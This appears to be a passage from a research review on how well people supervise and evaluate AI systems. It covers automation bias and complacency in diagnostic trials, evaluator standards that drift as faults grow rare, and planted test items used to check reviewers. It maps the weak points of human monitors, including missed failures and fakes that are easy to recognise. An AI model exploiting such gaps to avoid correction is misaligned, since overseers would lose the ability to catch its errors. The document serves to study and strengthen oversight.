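Even B's score helps only if people do better than the AI on the cases it marks as doubtful. They did in the DeepMind study, but the people who overruled the models in the study by Steyvers and colleagues did not. An AI's confidence alone can't show whether a person will do better, because it contains no information about what that person knows.

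The supervisor also has to respond sensibly to the confidence score. In the DeepMind study, the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and worked well for deciding which cases to send to people. But when people saw a low score beside the AI's verdict, they still followed the verdict too often. A developer may therefore get more from a good confidence score by using it to assign cases than by showing it to supervisors.

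### Self-confidence that follows the AI's

Someone who sees both an AI's answer and its confidence has to compare that confidence with their own, and the comparison is less useful if the AI's confidence changes theirs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested for this effect with 270 people, who used details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and rated their confidence each time. The AI was right on 80% of its cases, and its average confidence was 80.4%. Participants saw the AI's prediction only after giving their own, a safeguard that experiments on failing AIs also use.

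Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it. By the paper's standardised measure, about 70% of that shift remained in the last 40 cases, which they judged without the AI. The shift was smaller in the group that learned after each case whether they were right, and that group's confidence in the last stage did not differ reliably from its starting level. It made no reliable difference whether the AI advised participants, shared the decision with them or decided while they watched.

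Participants' confidence changed, but their accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout. Most were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% confidence made their calibration worse. At first, more confident participants were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17, but there was no reliable relationship in the two later stages.

When the AI was an adviser, participants with poorer calibration, whose confidence matched their accuracy less closely, were less likely to adopt its mistakes but also less likely to accept its corrections. Because the AI was right four times out of five, their final decisions were somewhat less accurate.

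Li and colleagues interpret the shift as people imitating the AI's confidence, but every participant saw the AI, so there was no comparison group to show how confidence would have changed without it. Most participants started below 80%, and getting used to the task could have raised their confidence towards that level. They point out that some people who started above the AI's level came down, but very high scores tend to fall on a second measurement anyway. The last stage followed within minutes, in a session designed to take half an hour, so the study did not test whether the shift would last until the next day. A stronger test would show two groups the same cases, one with an AI whose confidence averaged 60% and the other with an AI whose confidence averaged 90%, and check whether the groups' self-confidence still differed a week later.

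## Experiments in which a trusted AI fails

Supervisors have good reason to check an AI less after it has been right for months, but this reduced checking, called automation complacency, becomes a problem when the AI starts to fail. Automation bias is different: it is the tendency to accept a system's output and disregard evidence against it. A pharmacist who stops checking doses after a year of faultless software is complacent, but a pharmacist who accepts a wrong dose from new software on the first morning, when the right dose is printed on the packet, shows automation bias. Because complacency takes time to develop, an experiment that gives people a few wrong answers can demonstrate automation bias without testing for complacency.

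### Constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people worked at a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions elsewhere in the system. They also had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, that share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

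After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Tiredness can't easily explain the gap, since both groups had worked for the same length of time. A lack of skill can't explain it either, because people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the reliability varied.

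Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute such results to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do attends to the manual tasks at the expense of the automated one. Usually nothing bad happens, so skipping a check seems harmless and the habit grows stronger. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone doesn't overcome it. They also attribute automation bias partly to attention, because people can look directly at contradictory evidence without taking it in.

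On this account, complacency lowers people's accuracy with the AI but does not necessarily affect their accuracy without it. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, the habituation effect would be negative and the skilling effect zero. The remedy might then be fewer competing tasks, or a system that fails often enough to keep people checking it, rather than retraining. An annotator who has to meet a quota while checking AI answers faces competing demands much like those in the simulator.

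To show that complacency grows with exposure, an experimenter has to vary how many cases people see before the AI makes an error. Suppose reviewers all see the same wrong answer, half of them as their 5th case and half as their 45th, and the AI is right on everything else. If 60% of the early group and 40% of the late group catch it, 40 more cases of good performance have lowered the detection rate by 20 percentage points. If 40% catch it in both groups, reviewers follow the AI too readily, but exposure has not made them worse. Unlike most later experiments with AI, Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment comes close to this design, because the gap opened over time and depended on the automation's record.

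### Mammograms and heart sounds

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues designed to build trust before breaking it. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
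|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but even the most experienced group read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Every radiologist saw ten good suggestions at the start, so the figures don't show how much these contributed to the errors. A second group that saw a wrong suggestion immediately would have shown whether ten good ones are enough to make a radiologist less careful. The gap between the columns also overstates how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, since correct suggestions presumably raised the figures on the left.

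*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability fell from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Neely (2026) summarises these results in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

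This fall does not show that the physicians grew more complacent, because it could have occurred even if they never changed how closely they checked the AI. Suppose that throughout the trial they were right on 84% of cases where the AI was right and on 58% of cases where it was wrong. Their accuracy would then be 81% when the AI was 90% reliable and 58% when it was always wrong, which matches the trial's results. The trial also used the same descending order of reliability, so the AI was least reliable when the physicians had used it longest, and the effects of reliability and length of use are hard to separate. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, which may have made those cases harder for anyone.

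By the end the AI was wrong every time, but only six of the physicians (12.5%) volunteered that it had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said so.

The early stages of such a decline would be hard for anyone to notice. A physician working alone might be right on 70% of cases with two possible answers. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would agree with the AI on 66% of cases when it is 90% reliable, 54% when it is 60% reliable and 50% when it is 50% reliable. Over 20 cases, the drop from 66% to 54% means two or three more disagreements, and the physician might reasonably blame themselves for those. At 0% reliability, agreement would fall to 30%, which should be easy to notice. If most of the physicians still missed it, they had probably stopped comparing the AI's answers with their own independent judgments, or didn't trust those judgments enough to draw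 a conclusion from them.

Neely reports that 38% of the participants were still in training and describes the results as initial evidence. The AI also failed much more abruptly than most systems do in practice, which should have made the failure easier to notice. The low detection rate is therefore, if anything, more worrying for a system that declines slowly. Neely proposes that organisations test their reviewers with items whose answers are already known and set thresholds at which the machine must defer.

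### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal for keeping people independent is to make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a "cognitive forcing" technique, one of several that interrupt a quick decision so that the person has to think. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who judged first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first, and in the last block they were right on 52% of cases, against 65% for the other group. Because the trial had only 48 participants, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it is better evidence against relying on the technique as a safeguard.

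An earlier experiment gave more encouraging results. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed photographs of meals to 199 online workers. For each meal, the workers had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. A simulated AI made correct suggestions for three-quarters of the meals. For the rest, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and so suggested replacing another one.

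Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Others had one of three forcing designs. They answered first and could then revise, or waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. These are the results for finding the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
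|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people would still have done much better without the AI on the meals where it was wrong. Forcing also didn't reliably improve accuracy across all meals. The averages imply that people with a forcing design were right on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately. If that difference is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. A developer who compared average scores would then drop forcing just when the AI had become accurate enough to make people complacent.

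Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so the benefit comes from forcing techniques in general, not from judging first in particular. The more people trusted and liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that let its reviewers choose their own software could easily end up with the version that makes them least careful.

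Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking made the best complete replacement 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove, so they may have differed in how far they pursued the problem after noticing it.

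The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their conflicting results. Anyone who looks carefully at a photograph can see that the AI has overlooked the rice, and the workers did far better than chance without help, so their first judgments were worth defending. Someone who is unsure what they heard through a stethoscope has much less reason to defend a first judgment, especially when the picture doesn't match the sound. Judging before seeing the AI's answer preserves whatever independent judgment a person has, but it can't supply missing knowledge. It also doesn't stop the AI from affecting people in other ways. Li and colleagues' participants always answered before they saw the AI's prediction, and their confidence still moved towards the AI's.

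The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and used an AI whose error rate stayed the same. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the AI's mistakes in their analysis. Each block of questions contained three wrong suggestions at fixed positions, so they could get a rough measure of growing complacency from the same data by comparing how often people caught the first and the last. But any change across a dozen meals would probably be too small to detect.

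### Physicians who saw the evidence

A single wrong answer does limited damage if the supervisor learns from it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn that an AI is wrong when they see the outcome of every decision. What they learn matters more for lasting competence than a single error does, because they can carry a wrong lesson into later work.

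In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

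The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, involved a drug that had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether they received it or not. At the end of each experiment, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group of patients from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

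| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Useful drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Because of the false label, the average physician gave the useful drug to about ten fewer patients in the low-sensitivity group, and about five people who would have recovered did not.

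The label also affected the evidence physicians saw. At the average treatment rates, a physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. Because physicians treated more of these patients, about 65% of them recovered, compared with 48% of the low-sensitivity group. The AI's meaningless label therefore seemed to predict recovery, and it would have appeared correct to a developer who retrained the AI on recovery rates without accounting for who received the drug.

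This self-confirmation can't be the whole explanation. With the useless drug, patients recovered at the same rate whatever the physicians did, yet the gap between the two effectiveness ratings was slightly larger. Physicians also had plenty of evidence about patients labelled as having low sensitivity. On average they treated 11 and left 19 untreated, and about 70% of both the treated and the untreated recovered. They still rated the drug's effectiveness at 47 for these patients.

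Not all of this error is due to the AI. People commonly believe a useless treatment works when most patients recover anyway. The labels caused the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings, but Vinas and colleagues had no group that worked without labels, so their experiments don't show whether the labels also caused the belief that the drug worked at all.

It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on the labels coming from an AI. In an earlier version of the experiment, Vinas and colleagues gave members of the public similar labels without attributing them to an AI, and found the same pattern. Physicians' general attitudes to AI did not predict how often they gave the drug. Any official-looking classification might have had a similar effect.

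Vinas and colleagues also consider that the doctors may have been sensible to defer to the classifier. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had not heard whether anyone had tested the classifier, and medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The sample size partly supports this reading, because sixty patients are too few for one physician to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. A physician who began with some trust in the label could reasonably still have some at the end, but a rating of 68 for a drug that made no difference is much harder to defend.

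These results are a problem for the formal models of learning described earlier. In the model of Noti and colleagues, each use of a test moves the weight the doctor gives it closer to the correct value. The physicians here had immediate and accurate feedback, which few evaluators of AI systems get, yet on average their final beliefs still followed the AI's labels. A designer who shows people a misleading signal and hopes experience will correct their beliefs should first test whether it does.

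Vinas and colleagues report treatment rates for all 60 patients together, so their results don't show whether physicians followed the labels more or less over time. The physicians failed to learn, but that failure may have been present from the first patient. The researchers also didn't ask the physicians to treat unlabelled patients afterwards, which would have shown whether the false belief persisted without the AI.

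### Wrong advice to trained physicians

Physicians who have studied the weaknesses of AI might do better. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

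Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with errors averaged 73.3%, and the group without errors averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Across all six cases, the leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time in the group with errors and 90.5% in the group without.

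Those averages include three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the errors did no harm on those cases, they lowered the reasoning score on the other three by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT at all. If the errors affected only those who consulted it, their scores on the three cases with errors fell by about 40 points.

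Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of bad information. A doctor who found the same wrong diagnosis in a textbook, or heard it from a senior colleague, might have done just as badly. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, describes automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions. To demonstrate over-reliance, a researcher needs a comparison, but both groups in the trial had ChatGPT, and neither received the same errors from a human source.

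The objection is right that the trial doesn't justify the word "bias". Showing that the physicians trusted the AI too much would require a group that received the same errors under a colleague's name. The trial also leaves open whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none, which would require an unaided group. But for a hospital that relies on physicians to catch an AI's mistakes, the drop in scores matters even if a bad textbook would have caused it too. These physicians had training and access to other sources, which people usually recommend as safeguards, and they still missed enough errors to lower their scores considerably. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether the training helped.

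The trial covered six cases in 75 minutes, so it measures one-off error. The physicians presumably arrived with some trust in ChatGPT from ordinary use, but the researchers did not vary that trust. If exposure had any effect during the session, it may have made the physicians more careful, since half of the recommendations were wrong and an alert physician could have become suspicious by the third case.

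A second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The rating and light were based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians who received these nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

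The result is promising but imprecise, and because every physician who received the nudge saw both parts, we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The traffic light probably accounts for most of the improvement, because it marks the cases that need checking, whereas a general accuracy figure indicates how much to trust ChatGPT overall. In that respect the nudge resembles the better of the two confidence scores discussed in the previous section. It may therefore have raised physicians' scores by giving them a second opinion, without making them any more vigilant.

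The light also works only if the other models can detect the error. An error that researchers insert into a sound recommendation may make it inconsistent with the rest of the case, and three unaltered models could detect that fairly easily. They would be less likely to flag a mistake that they would also have made, and a green light would then make the wrong answer more convincing. Physicians could also become complacent. After months in which green had nearly always meant correct, they might stop reading the recommendations under it, and a trial of six cases is too short to test this.

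## Experiments on drifting standards

As a learner improves, its faults become rarer, and this alone can change what its evaluators count as a fault. Such evaluator drift can occur without a misleading display or any loss of evaluator skill. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator flags 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones when half of all outputs are flawed. Training then cuts the flawed share to 10%. The table shows the next 100 outputs if the evaluator keeps the old standard or begins to flag outputs more or less readily. The evaluator's ability to tell flawed work from sound is about the same in every row.

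| | Flawed outputs | Flaws flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| After, same standard | 10 | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| After, flags more readily | 10 | 9 | 30 | 39 |
| After, flags less readily | 10 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Experiments have led evaluators to flag more readily in some cases and less readily in others. An evaluator who flags more readily hides most of the learner's improvement, and 30 of the 39 complaints would train the learner away from sound work. An evaluator who flags less readily makes the learner look nearly faultless but approves six of its ten remaining flaws.

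### Blue dots and unethical proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people widen a category as its members become rare. In the first of its seven studies, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range. After the 200th dot, that share fell in steps to 6% for one group and stayed at 50% for the other. The group that saw fewer blue dots began calling shades blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the other group's judgments of each shade stayed the same. The composition effect can't explain this change, because the study compared early and late judgments of the same shades.

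The widening was hard to prevent. It happened even when students knew in advance that blue dots would become rarer, and when the drop was sudden. In a study of 91 students, some were asked to judge a dot the same way if they saw it again. Their shift was slightly larger, by the study's statistical measure, than that of students who weren't asked. Adding a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants made the shift about 30% smaller than with no request, but did not eliminate it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the dots blue.

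Similarly, as threatening faces became rarer, 48 students began to see threats in faces they had previously judged harmless. In the last study, participants acted as an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. Once unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. This task is the closest of the seven to AI supervision, since an evaluator who applies a content policy also reads short texts and decides whether each one is acceptable.

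### Missed weapons and missed cancers

People searching a cluttered picture for an object usually react to rarity in the opposite way. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people often miss rare items. In an artificial baggage-screening task, reducing the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

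*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rarer, people became much less willing to report one (a stricter criterion, in signal detection terms), by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. The analysis also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, but the direction of the effect still looks secure.

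Experts seem to show the same effect at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing a planted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

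| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, seven of these were found by all six readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The error rates imply a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory. They also imply a lower d′ in the clinic (1.4 against 1.8), but with only 50 cancers that difference could easily be due to chance.

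The two settings differed in the consequences of a false alarm as well as in how rare cancer was. Flagging a healthy woman's mammogram in the clinic means calling her back for more tests, whereas in the laboratory it has no consequences. This could have made the radiologists readier to flag cases in the laboratory even if cancer had been equally rare there. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder for what they take to be real patients. That seems right about effort, but it doesn't rule out an effect from this difference in consequences.

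Some misses may have nothing to do with standards. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to these lapses. A reviewer who misses a problem because their mind wandered hasn't changed their view of what a problem is, and would benefit more from a break than from clearer instructions.

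### Feedback and the direction of drift

Levari's participants, unlike those in the other line of research, never found out whether they were right. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this mattered. It analysed data from 51 online workers who judged two series of 600 dots, one with feedback after every answer and one without. In both series the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Once blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same.

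Lyu and colleagues propose that people watch different things in the two conditions. Without feedback, they can notice only how often they give each answer. The evaluator in the first table who keeps the same standard goes from flagging 50 outputs in 100 to flagging 26, and might conclude that they have become too lax. With feedback, people can see their errors. The same evaluator used to make ten misses and ten false alarms in every 100 outputs, and now makes two misses and 18 false alarms. Because nearly all of their errors are now false alarms, they flag less.

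Flagging less is even the best strategy for an evaluator who wants as many correct verdicts as possible. When 10% of outputs are flawed, the evaluator in the table would be most accurate, at about 92%, if they flagged so rarely that they caught only a third of the flaws. A developer who reports results to evaluators after every item and pays them for overall accuracy would in effect be paying them to miss most of the remaining flaws.

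A second experiment, with 48 people and a range of shapes from bumpy to rounded, complicates the result. Feedback again made people less willing to report the rare shape. But without feedback, only people who had not yet done the feedback series widened the category. The others seem to have carried over what they had learned from the feedback about how rare the shape was.

Results are also less symmetrical in tasks closer to real work. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments on spotting road hazards and finding cancerous blood cells. In these, feedback made people reluctant to report rare targets, but withholding it produced no reliable shift in either direction. Fingerprint examiners behaved the same way in a study that Lyu and colleagues cite. Across the search experiments in the meta-analysis, feedback after every trial made the shift larger by about one standard deviation. Summaries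 after a block of trials made no reliable difference, although all the evidence for this comes from one publication.

Most people who rate AI outputs seldom learn whether they were right. If their work resembles judging dots, they will object to more and more trivial faults as the learner improves. That is a reasonable guess for a contractor who marks single answers as harmful or harmless, but a worse one for a programmer looking for one bad step in a long log, because that task is a search. The mammogram study also suggests that a lack of feedback doesn't reliably keep people alert. Radiologists can't immediately check a screening verdict, yet they missed more cancers in the clinic. They presumably knew from training and experience that cancer is rare, and evaluators who have heard that a new model is excellent may similarly expect faults to be rare.

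A developer therefore can't correct for drift by assuming its direction, but could find the direction by having people re-rate some old outputs. Feedback can also push the standard the other way. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about misses led people to flag too much, so whoever selects the feedback has a good deal of control over the standard.

### Criteria that change during grading

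People in these experiments changed their standard without intending to, but evaluators of AI outputs also change theirs on purpose. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners experienced in building products on language models use a tool that turns a person's criteria and grades into automatic checks. The provided task was to judge lists of well-known people and things that GPT-3.5 had extracted from 100 tweets. Participants gave each output a thumbs up or down and had up to 40 minutes to settle on a set of checks.

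Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another participant had a rule against hashtags, then had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and commented, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

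Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that nobody can fully define the criteria before seeing outputs. They doubt that more time would settle the criteria, since people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. The conclusion is plausible, but nine people in one short session can't establish it, and the study did not measure whether the revised criteria produced better grades.

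Whether revising a standard is learning or error depends partly on what the standard is for. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. Similarly, an evaluator who picks the better of two answers should adjust to what is available, but one who decides whether an answer gives dangerous medical advice should keep the same threshold however good the other answers have become.

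Even a fixed standard can need clarifying, and the hashtag question looks like learning because the output exposed an ambiguity in the original rule. The move from "all" to "most" proper nouns is harder to defend. If the product can tolerate a few stray entries, the participants discovered that their first rule was too strict. Otherwise, they lowered the requirement to what the model could do, and training on their grades would not reward a learner for doing better.

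Regrading helps to distinguish a better criterion from a drifting standard. Someone who has found a better criterion can state it and apply it to earlier outputs, and several participants did go back to change their grades. Levari's students judged the same shade differently but had no new reason for doing so. A stricter test would give two groups the same outputs in opposite orders. If both groups end up with the same criteria, they have probably learned something about the task. If their criteria depend on which outputs they saw last, the order has influenced their standards.

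Earlier items can also influence later grades directly. One of Shankar's participants said twice that they had given a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to be consistent with previous grades. Grading this way would improve a rater's score on a consistency check, although it preserves early mistakes. How much one item affects the next in ordinary rating is less certain. In the odour ratings that Mignemi and colleagues analysed, the evidence for such an influence was weak. Showing each evaluator the outputs in a different random order is a simple precaution that stops the influence from consistently favouring one version of a model, though it doesn't remove it.

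### Planted threat images

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so many countries require a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, explosive or other weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how screeners learn at once whether they caught a projected image or failed to respond to it in time, and see a different message if they raised an alarm over a bag without one. Managers use the records to monitor individuals, and in the United States a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training.

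The system may also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research showing that airports that had adopted it detected more threats than those that had not, and that screeners found the work more engaging. These results are encouraging but hard to evaluate, because the airports may have differed in other ways and the performance data are secret.

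In Becker and colleagues' own experiments on planting, students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. In the ordinary condition, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained one, each followed by feedback, raised the overall share to 25%, and students found more of the Ts in the original displays. Scattering the extra displays through the session worked about as well as showing a similar set, also with feedback, in one block.

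When 67 students looked for either a T or an O and every planted target was the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain the difference. In another experiment, 80% of the planted targets were one letter. The share of that letter found in ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The share of the other letter found rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, but this increase could be chance. Planting the common letter helped even without feedback, so much of the effect seems to come from making that target feel less rare.

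Figures from a game fit this account. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. People apparently adjust to how often each kind of item appears, not just to how often they find anything.

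Planting can also increase false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked, bursts of common targets with feedback, and that it also increased false alarms. Becker's students rarely raised false alarms with or without planting, but a T is hard to mistake for anything else once seen. Planting is also not always better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

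Fake test items measure evaluators less reliably when they are recognisable as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the system. They studied the problem with security officers and images from an international airport. A screener who can spot the pasted edges of a fake gun may score very well without being good at finding real ones.

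Frequency is harder to fix. Planting items makes targets more common, so a score on those items measures how well people do at the higher frequency, and their performance could drop if the planting stopped. Evans and colleagues largely avoided this by planting very few cases, but each radiologist then saw only about seven of them, far too few for an individual score. Suppose an evaluator reviews 5,000 outputs a month, of which 1% are flawed. Adding 100 known flaws would give a usable estimate of the evaluator's hit rate but almost triple the share of flawed outputs, to 2.9%.

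Developers who plant errors in AI outputs face the same choice, and they can plant only the kinds of error they already know about. Becker's results suggest that planting errors would make evaluators better at finding those kinds but not new ones, which a changing learner is likely to produce.

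## Experiments on teaching, practice and taking the AI away

Planting known errors among an evaluator's cases changes what they practise on, so a developer could also choose the planted cases to teach the evaluator. The best cases for this depend on what the evaluator already gets wrong. For example, a reviewer who trusts every confident answer needs different cases from one who distrusts every long answer.

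### Examples that rule out mistaken rules

Machine teaching is the problem of choosing examples that will lead a student to a known rule. *Unlearn What You Have Learned* (2018) describes it as the inverse of machine learning, which finds a rule from examples. The teacher is a program that has the correct rule and a model of how the student learns. In the simplest model, the student drops a rule as soon as one example contradicts it, and the teacher looks for the shortest list of examples that leaves only the correct rule.

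People are less strict than that. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, assume that a person keeps a rule until an example contradicts it, then switches at random to another, favouring rules that fit the examples so far. Each contradiction multiplies a rule's weight by

1 / (1 + e^(αc)),

where c is how confidently the rule gives the wrong answer and α is how strongly people react to contradictions. With α = 2, a contradiction multiplies the weight by 0.12 when c = 1, but only by 0.38 when c = 0.25. Clear examples therefore correct people more effectively than borderline ones.

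One of their tasks was to recognise an invented insect, the Vespula, which usually has a large head in a contrasting colour. Suppose a worker is equally likely to start with any of three rules: the correct one, which uses size and colour; "large heads are Vespula", which is wrong on 20% of pictures; and "small heads are Vespula", which is wrong on 80%. If every contradiction has c = 1, the expected error rate changes as follows:

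| Examples shown | Expected error |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| A small-headed Vespula | 39% |
| A typical Vespula | 14% |
| Two typical Vespula | 10.5% |
| A typical Vespula, then a small-headed one | 9.6% |

Showing the small-headed Vespula first makes matters worse, because some workers who give up the rule "large heads" switch to "small heads". Once a typical Vespula has made "small heads" unlikely, the small-headed one becomes the better example to show. Singla and colleagues' program picks examples one at a time on much the same basis, and it moved from easy examples to harder ones without being programmed to. They prove that its list of examples is close to the shortest possible.

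They tested it on 1,600 crowdworkers, who sorted the invented insects, butterflies and moths, or woodpeckers. For butterflies, they had 60 other workers label the pictures and inferred each worker's rule, to find out which mistaken rules people used. After the lesson, workers judged 10 or 16 new pictures without feedback. Workers taught by the program made fewer errors than untaught workers in all three tasks (p ≤ 0.01). The advantage over randomly chosen examples was less certain, with p-values of 0.05 for insects and 0.07 for woodpeckers. The evidence that practice with feedback helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that choosing the examples does.

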